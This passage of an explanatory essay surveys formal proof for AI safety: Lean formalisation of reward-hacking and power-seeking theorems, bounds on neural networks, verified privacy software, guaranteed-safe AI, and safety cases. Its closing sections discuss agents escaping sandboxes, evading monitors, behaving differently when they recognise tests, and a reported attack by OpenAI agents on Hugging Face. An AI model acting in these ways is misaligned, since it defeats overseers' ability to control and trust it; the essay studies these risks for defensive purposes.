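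Theorems about reward hacking and power-seeking need much of the same background, so a single library of finite environments would help with both. The library could draw on earlier work. Sonoda and colleagues list a 2021 Rocq project proving that two standard methods for finding optimal policies converge, and *AI4SLT* cites 2025 Lean work on reinforcement learning. Game theory needs more attention. lunatic at large found it "almost completely absent" from mathlib, with only scattered attempts to formalize it elsewhere.

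### A volunteer project

The Equational Theories Project succeeded largely because it had millions of independent questions that newcomers could understand. AI safety has no obvious counterpart, but volunteers could still set a measurable goal by choosing a hundred theorems from the literature and recording how many have a Lean statement that two experts have approved, and how many have a proof. A public list would also prevent duplicated work. Sonoda's group and the *AI4SLT* group, for example, both independently formalised Dudley's entropy integral bound.

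Small environments could supply many simpler tasks. Skalse and colleagues study one with two rooms, in which a system starts in either room with equal probability and chooses its next room at each step. The reward depends on the current room and the next one, and each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. There are four deterministic policies: always go to room 0, always go to room 1, always stay, and always switch. These policies have 24 possible rankings without ties, but reward functions can produce only 12 of them.

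Each of the 24 answers has a short certificate. To show that a ranking is possible, a volunteer only has to supply the rewards. Suppose the system gets 0 for staying in room 0, 3 for moving from room 0 to room 1, 2 for moving back, and 1.1 for staying in room 1. Then "go to room 0" has an expected return of 1, "stay" 1.1, "go to room 1" 3.15 and "switch" 5. To show that a ranking is impossible, one can use an equation that holds for any rewards:

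2 × (go to room 0) + 2 × (go to room 1) = 3 × (stay) + (switch).

If both "go to" policies had higher returns than the other two, the left side would be greater than the right, so no reward function gives such a ranking. Lean can check this kind of arithmetic easily, and larger environments would provide thousands of similar questions.

Programs like FairBot would provide many more. A hundred of them can be paired in 5,050 ways, counting each program against itself, and Barasz and colleagues describe a method for working out each result. Both projects would be easy to divide among strangers, though it isn't clear that the answers would matter much for safety. The projects might be most useful for testing the definitions and attracting people who could then help with harder theorems.

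The organisers could also make it easier to join by avoiding infinite sets where possible. For the debate theorem, Irving wrote his own type for probability distributions with finitely many outcomes, because using mathlib's more general type required him to prove that averages exist. He suggested adding his type to mathlib. Infinite sets are unavoidable in the generalisation bound, since modern learning theory deals with infinite classes of functions, so the bound would be a poor first task for a newcomer.

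Maintainers who know both AI safety and Lean would probably be the hardest to find. The debate theorem had an unusual advantage because one of the paper's authors wrote the Lean version. He thanked Eric Wieser for a careful review that improved the code. A larger project could pair a safety researcher, who checks that each definition matches the paper's intended meaning, with an experienced Lean user, who checks that others can build on it.

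Someone would also have to maintain the code. Reservoir's *debate* page lists a dependency on mathlib v4.8.0, while Lean had reached version 4.34 by September 2026. The old proof is still valid, but anyone combining it with current work must update it first. Moving general-purpose parts into mathlib would reduce this work, if mathlib's reviewers accepted them.

AI systems can now write long Lean proofs, so volunteers might do the most good by writing definitions and theorem statements. The author lunatic at large calls on people to do this before AI systems become better at proving theorems. Without game theory in mathlib, the author would have no framework for checking an AI system's proofs about the author's own research questions, even if the system reasoned perfectly.

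### Do these proofs need checking?

A sceptic could answer that most of these proofs are short enough to read, and that the serious doubts are about their assumptions. With debate, people worry that humans will make bad judges or that training will produce dishonest debaters, not that the proof has a gap. Formalising the theorem solves neither problem, and a Lean proof might even make the whole proposal look safer than it is.

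The sceptic is right about where the main doubts lie. But the power-seeking proofs take up a long appendix, and even a short proof can be wrong, as in the paper on reward hacking. Its second theorem is about any finite set of policies in which at least two have different visit counts. It states that for every reward function there is another that is unhackable with it, ranks the policies differently, and doesn't give them all the same return.

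This is false for a set of exactly two policies. Suppose the first reward function gives policy p a higher return than policy q, and a second function also gives them different returns. If the second function ranks p higher, the two functions rank the policies identically. If it ranks q higher, the two functions are hackable.

The proof miscounts the dimensions of the set of reward functions that give every policy the same return. It treats this common return as fixed, although it can vary, and so gets one dimension too few. The theorem becomes true with the added assumption that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on a single line. The mistake doesn't affect the main theorem and has little practical importance, but Lean would not have accepted the proof.

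Formalisation can also expose assumptions. To handle infinite classes of functions, Sonoda and colleagues had to work out exactly when the largest gap over a class has a well-defined probability. They could not find all the conditions stated together in standard texts. They also describe an earlier Lean proof about a very simple learning method, which showed that textbooks often take a similar condition for granted. These assumptions were technical, though, and a proof assistant would not have led anyone to ask whether new data will resemble old data.

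Formalising these results would be most useful for letting people change an assumption and see what still holds. Someone could replace "optimal" with "nearly optimal" in the power-seeking theorems, and Lean would mark every step that no longer works. Researchers could also put both definitions of reward hacking in one library and prove when a pair of reward functions that is safe under one definition is also safe under the other.

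## Formal proofs about trained AI systems

The theorems in the previous section are about every policy in an environment or every function in a class, but a developer about to release a system needs to know about that particular system. In principle this is also a mathematical question, because a trained neural network is a function. It multiplies its input numbers by fixed numbers called weights, adds the results, applies a simple rule and repeats this over several layers. Anyone with the weights could write the whole function in Lean. But training adjusts the weights to produce good results, which does not necessarily make the function's properties easy to prove.

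### Bounding a network's output

The simple rule is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers alone. Take a tiny network with one input x, between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

Suppose the network is safe to use if y stays below 0.6. One way to prove such a limit is to work out a range for each part of the calculation in turn:

1. 2x − 1 is between −1 and 1, so ReLU(2x − 1) is between 0 and 1.
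2. x − 0.5 is between −0.5 and 0.5, so ReLU(x − 0.5) is between 0 and 0.5.
3. The first term is at most 1 and the second is at least 0, so y is at most 1.

The proof is valid, but the true maximum is 0.5. The first term reaches 1 only when x is 1, and then the second term is 0.5. Step 3 combines the first term's largest value with a value the second term takes only when x is 0.5 or less, because the ranges don't include the fact that both terms depend on the same x. The developer therefore can't tell whether the network is unsafe or the bound is loose.

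There are two ways to tighten the bound. One is to split the inputs into smaller ranges. With 20 ranges of width 0.05, the highest bound comes from the range 0.95 to 1, where the first term is at most 1 and the second at least 0.45, so y is at most 0.55. That is enough here, but a network with 100 inputs would need 20¹⁰⁰ combinations of ranges. The other way is to treat positive and negative inputs to each ReLU as separate cases. If x is below 0.5, both terms are 0. Otherwise y is (2x − 1) − (x − 0.5) = x − 0.5, which is at most 0.5. This gives the exact answer, but a network with 300 ReLUs can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases.

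In a network with many layers, each layer usually widens ranges that are already too wide, so the final bound may be too loose to prove anything useful. Starting from a very narrow range helps, which is one reason to prove local robustness, the claim that small changes to one particular input don't change the answer. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that automated proofs about networks have mostly been of this kind. Such a proof may show that a network still recognises one photograph of a stop sign after slight changes to its pixels, but it doesn't cover other photographs.

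### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Gross and colleagues wanted to prove something about how a network behaves on every possible input. They used mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to work out what algorithm a network has learned. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one layer and, judging by its dimensions, about 8,300 weights. On average, the transformers give the right answer for 99.92 per cent of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

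Each proof has two parts. One is a program that calculates a number from a network's weights. The other is a general argument that, for any network of this design, the number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network completes the proof, so the researchers measured a proof's length by the amount of computation. They tried 102 strategies, including these:

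| Strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Bound parts of the network separately | 2 million | 34.9% |
| The same, with a better way of combining the parts | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate two of the parts | 2 million | 61.0% |

The second strategy relies on understanding how the network reads its input. The network takes a weighted average across the input positions, giving a number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it. The largest number therefore dominates the average, and the network copies it to the output. Because the network averages, a mixture of smaller numbers can't cause a larger error than the worst of them would alone. For the input 9, 20, 5, 12, the proof only needs to check inputs made up of 20,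 12 and 9 and inputs made up of 20, 12 and 5. Both include 12 because it is the last number, and the network produces its answer at the last position. This makes the proof about four million times shorter, and the bound is still above 95 per cent.

The third strategy gives a loose bound because, like the interval proof, it uses the worst case for each part even if no single input could produce all of them together. The improved version separates out what depends mainly on a number that two parts share, and takes its worst case across both parts together. This doubles the bound with about the same amount of computation.

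Gross and colleagues found that a better understanding of a network allowed shorter proofs, and that the bounds were tighter for networks that fitted the simplified description more closely. A bound can therefore also be used to test an explanation of a network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this use because it favors explanations that are accurate and simple.

However, the method may not work for much larger networks. When the researchers approximated three of a network's components separately, each error was small. But they had to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way, so their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error and proved nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. One remedy they suggest is to estimate the typical error instead of the worst case, but this would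 no longer give a guarantee.

Besides size, another obstacle is specifying what to prove. The researchers had an exact specification, "the largest of four numbers", and could treat every input as equally likely. To prove that a language model gives harmless answers, someone would have to define harm and say which questions people will ask.

A developer could also replace the network with an ordinary program and prove that the program is correct instead. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an automated method that studied a small network trained to add numbers and wrote a Python program to do the same job. The researchers then used Dafny, a language for verified software, to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly. The speaker calls this a toy example. This approach also works only for tasks that somebody can describe exactly,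 and people use neural networks largely for tasks they can't.

### Software with an exact guarantee

Formal proof works much better for software designed with a proof in mind. One example is SampCert, verified software for differential privacy, which is a way of publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member.

Suppose a hospital publishes how many of its patients have a certain disease, and adds random noise to the count so that nobody can work out whether a particular patient is included. The method is differentially private with parameter ε if adding or removing one patient's record changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. This factor is close to 1 when ε is small. If ε is 0.1, the probability can change by at most about 11 per cent.

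The hospital can achieve this by drawing the noise k from the discrete Laplace distribution, which gives k a probability proportional to e^(−ε|k|). If the true count is 40, it publishes 43 when the noise is 3. If the true count is 41, the noise has to be 2, which is e^ε times as likely. One patient can change the count by at most 1, so the same limit holds for every result.

This argument works only if the program produces noise with those probabilities. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024), the paper on SampCert, points out that any mistake in the sampling may destroy the guarantee. Testing is a poor way to find such mistakes because a slight error in the probabilities may not show up in a few thousand samples. The paper therefore gives Lean proofs that its programs for Laplace and Gaussian noise sample exactly from the intended distributions. The proofs rely heavily on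 mathlib, for instance to show that Gaussian noise satisfies another common definition of privacy.

The proofs also made it safer to speed up the code, since the developers could check that a faster version was still correct. The code they extracted from Lean runs faster than an earlier program for Gaussian noise. Baanen and colleagues cite SampCert as a use of mathlib in industry research.

SampCert's guarantee meets the three conditions from the previous section: its claims are purely mathematical, experts agree on the definitions, and the proofs exist. A hospital that uses it still has to trust its source of random bits and the program that extracts code from Lean. It also has to choose ε based on how much privacy patients deserve, which can't be proved in Lean.

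### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers hope to give AI systems guarantees of this kind about their effects on the world. David Dalrymple and colleagues set out the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
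- a verifier, which provides a proof that the system satisfies the specification in the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it won't

Suppose an AI system controls the temperature of a greenhouse. In the world model, the controller halves the difference from the target temperature each minute, and then the weather changes the temperature by at most 1 degree. The specification requires the temperature to stay within 2 degrees of the target. If the temperature starts within 2 degrees, the controller brings it within 1 degree and the weather adds at most 1, so it is still within 2 degrees after a minute. The same reasoning applies to every later minute.

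The guarantee depends on two claims that the proof assumes. The first is that the controller halves the difference. If the controller is a small neural network, methods like interval bounds might prove this. The second is that the weather never changes the temperature by more than 1 degree in a minute, which somebody has to measure. If a storm breaks a window, the temperature may change faster than that and the plants may die, even though the proof is still valid. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore calls for a world model that covers everything relevant to the specification, though not the whole world, and that errs on the side of caution where feasible.

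The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop these methods. Dalrymple was its first director. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, that the original plan was to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees.

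The programme has since changed. In an interview in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had stopped a competition for teams to develop specialised AI because ordinary frontier models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

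The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. By December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* listed eight projects, sharing £22 million, to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware is secure. Their subjects include the code on Android devices and ways to contain AI agents. HACMS, an earlier programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, is a precedent. Ammann reports that its verified components, such as the operating system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

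When ARIA gave up its original plan, it cited the pace of AI progress and the lack of international agreement, not a failure of the mathematics. Still, the new projects mostly seek guarantees like SampCert's, about software that people can specify exactly. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. No one has yet demonstrated guarantees about what a powerful AI system does in the world.

### Objections and replies

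In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such guarantees were not coming any time soon. His basic objection is that people can prove things about symbols but not about the physical world. Engineers used PropCheck to verify software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. The proof covered bugs in the software, but not a faulty transistor or the landing itself. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

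He also thinks the most worrying threats are too complicated to model. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, researchers would have to predict its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Researchers would also need data on the body's starting condition, and a map of a millionth of one human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. For misinformation, it isn't clear what to specify, since a genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people.

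Another objection is that even if somebody produces the proof, users may be unable to tell whether it applies to the system they are using. A buyer can check the proof that comes with a DNA synthesis machine, but can't easily check that the machine matches the one in the proof. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet has no way to check which system is answering.

A commenter on the post complained that Dickson was attacking a much harder proposal than the ones researchers had made. For example, a paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, which Dickson also criticises, describes a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This is much easier to achieve, because a proof could show that the machine's software rejects every sequence on a list. But biologists would have to decide what belongs on the list, and an unknown pathogen would not be on it. Dalrymple and colleagues were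 more ambitious and, by Dickson's account, hoped to prove for any particular sequence that the risk of harmful uses stays below a chosen limit. Dickson describes advocates as promising a failure rate of zero, but *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows a limit on the probability of failure instead. That limit would still depend on the world model being right.

In the comments on the post, Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but thought people could avoid many of the difficulties by designing systems to be verifiable. No program can verify all possible software, but engineers don't need one if they write software together with its proof. He also argued that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday events, and that engineers have precise models based on them. Another commenter answered that those models rely on approximations that each suit a particular situation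 and that engineers often choose by experiment.

Omohundro expected verification to take little effort with the help of AI. He cited several experts who predicted that AI systems would prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026. Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests that the experts were right. But it doesn't answer Dickson's objection, since he had already accepted that AI would help with proofs. He doubted that it would help soon enough with building models, writing specifications and collecting data, and a Lean proof about whole numbers requires none of these.

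A commenter who likes verified software pointed out that a proof can show that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, or that no attacker can make it misbehave. Proving that the program won't harm something else is far harder, because someone would first have to describe every system it could reach and every way it could cause damage. For example, a series of innocent-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database on the other side of the world.

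Omohundro's own aims were mostly on the easier side of this line. He wanted to protect software, cryptography and hardware from attacks by AI, and to let people use designs from an untrusted AI system if they come with a proof that a trusted program can check. Lean users already treat AI-written mathematics this way. Another commenter objected that an AI system could also act outside the protected infrastructure, and Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk also on FAR.AI's website, takes a similar position to these critics. It argues that AI should help people write verified software, but that this is no substitute for other work on AI safety.

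### What a proof can settle in a safety case

Developers can use proofs for just part of an argument that a system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments.

OpenAI proposed on 29 September 2026 to work towards safety cases for training AI models. In July a group of its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. They do not mention formal proof, but one can ask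 where it would help:

| Measure OpenAI recommends | What a proof could show | What else people need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Keep agents in a sandbox | no program inside can send data out, given a model of the hardware | whether the real machines match the model |
| Store records so that nobody can alter them | the storage software never overwrites an entry | whether someone with physical access could |
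| Hide a model's written reasoning from the programs that grade it | that text never reaches a grader | whether the model's reasoning then stays honest |
| Pause training automatically after a serious alert | every such alert stops the run | whether the monitor raises an alert when it should |
| Avoid rewarding models for cheating | very little | whether the model has learned to behave well |

The sandbox is probably the best place to start with formal proofs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out. Such tests can find holes but can't show that none remain. A proof could rule out whole classes of holes, as the work on seL4 did, though only for the parts of the system somebody has modelled.

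The monitor is different because nobody has exactly defined the misbehaviour it should detect. OpenAI recommends a monitor with high recall, meaning it catches a large share of misaligned actions, and developers have to measure that share. Suppose a monitor catches all 300 misaligned actions in a test. A monitor that missed 1 in 100 would do this only about 5 per cent of the time, so the developer has fairly good evidence that this one misses fewer. Lean could check the calculation, but the calculation assumes that the 300 actions are independent and typical of what the model will do later. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so OpenAI also wants developers to track how often this happens and to stop if it passes a threshold. People have to choose that threshold, though a proof could show that the software enforces it.

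Combining the measures also takes judgement. If agents escape the sandbox in 1 run out of 1,000 and the monitor misses 1 escape in 100, an escape goes unnoticed in 1 run out of 100,000, provided the two failures are independent. They may well not be, since an agent that can escape a sandbox is probably also better than most at avoiding a monitor. The argument for using two proof checkers has the same weakness. OpenAI says it decides at each stage whether its protections together are sufficient for what the model can do. Its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee may review the decision, and they have to judge how far the failures are linked and how much risk is acceptable.
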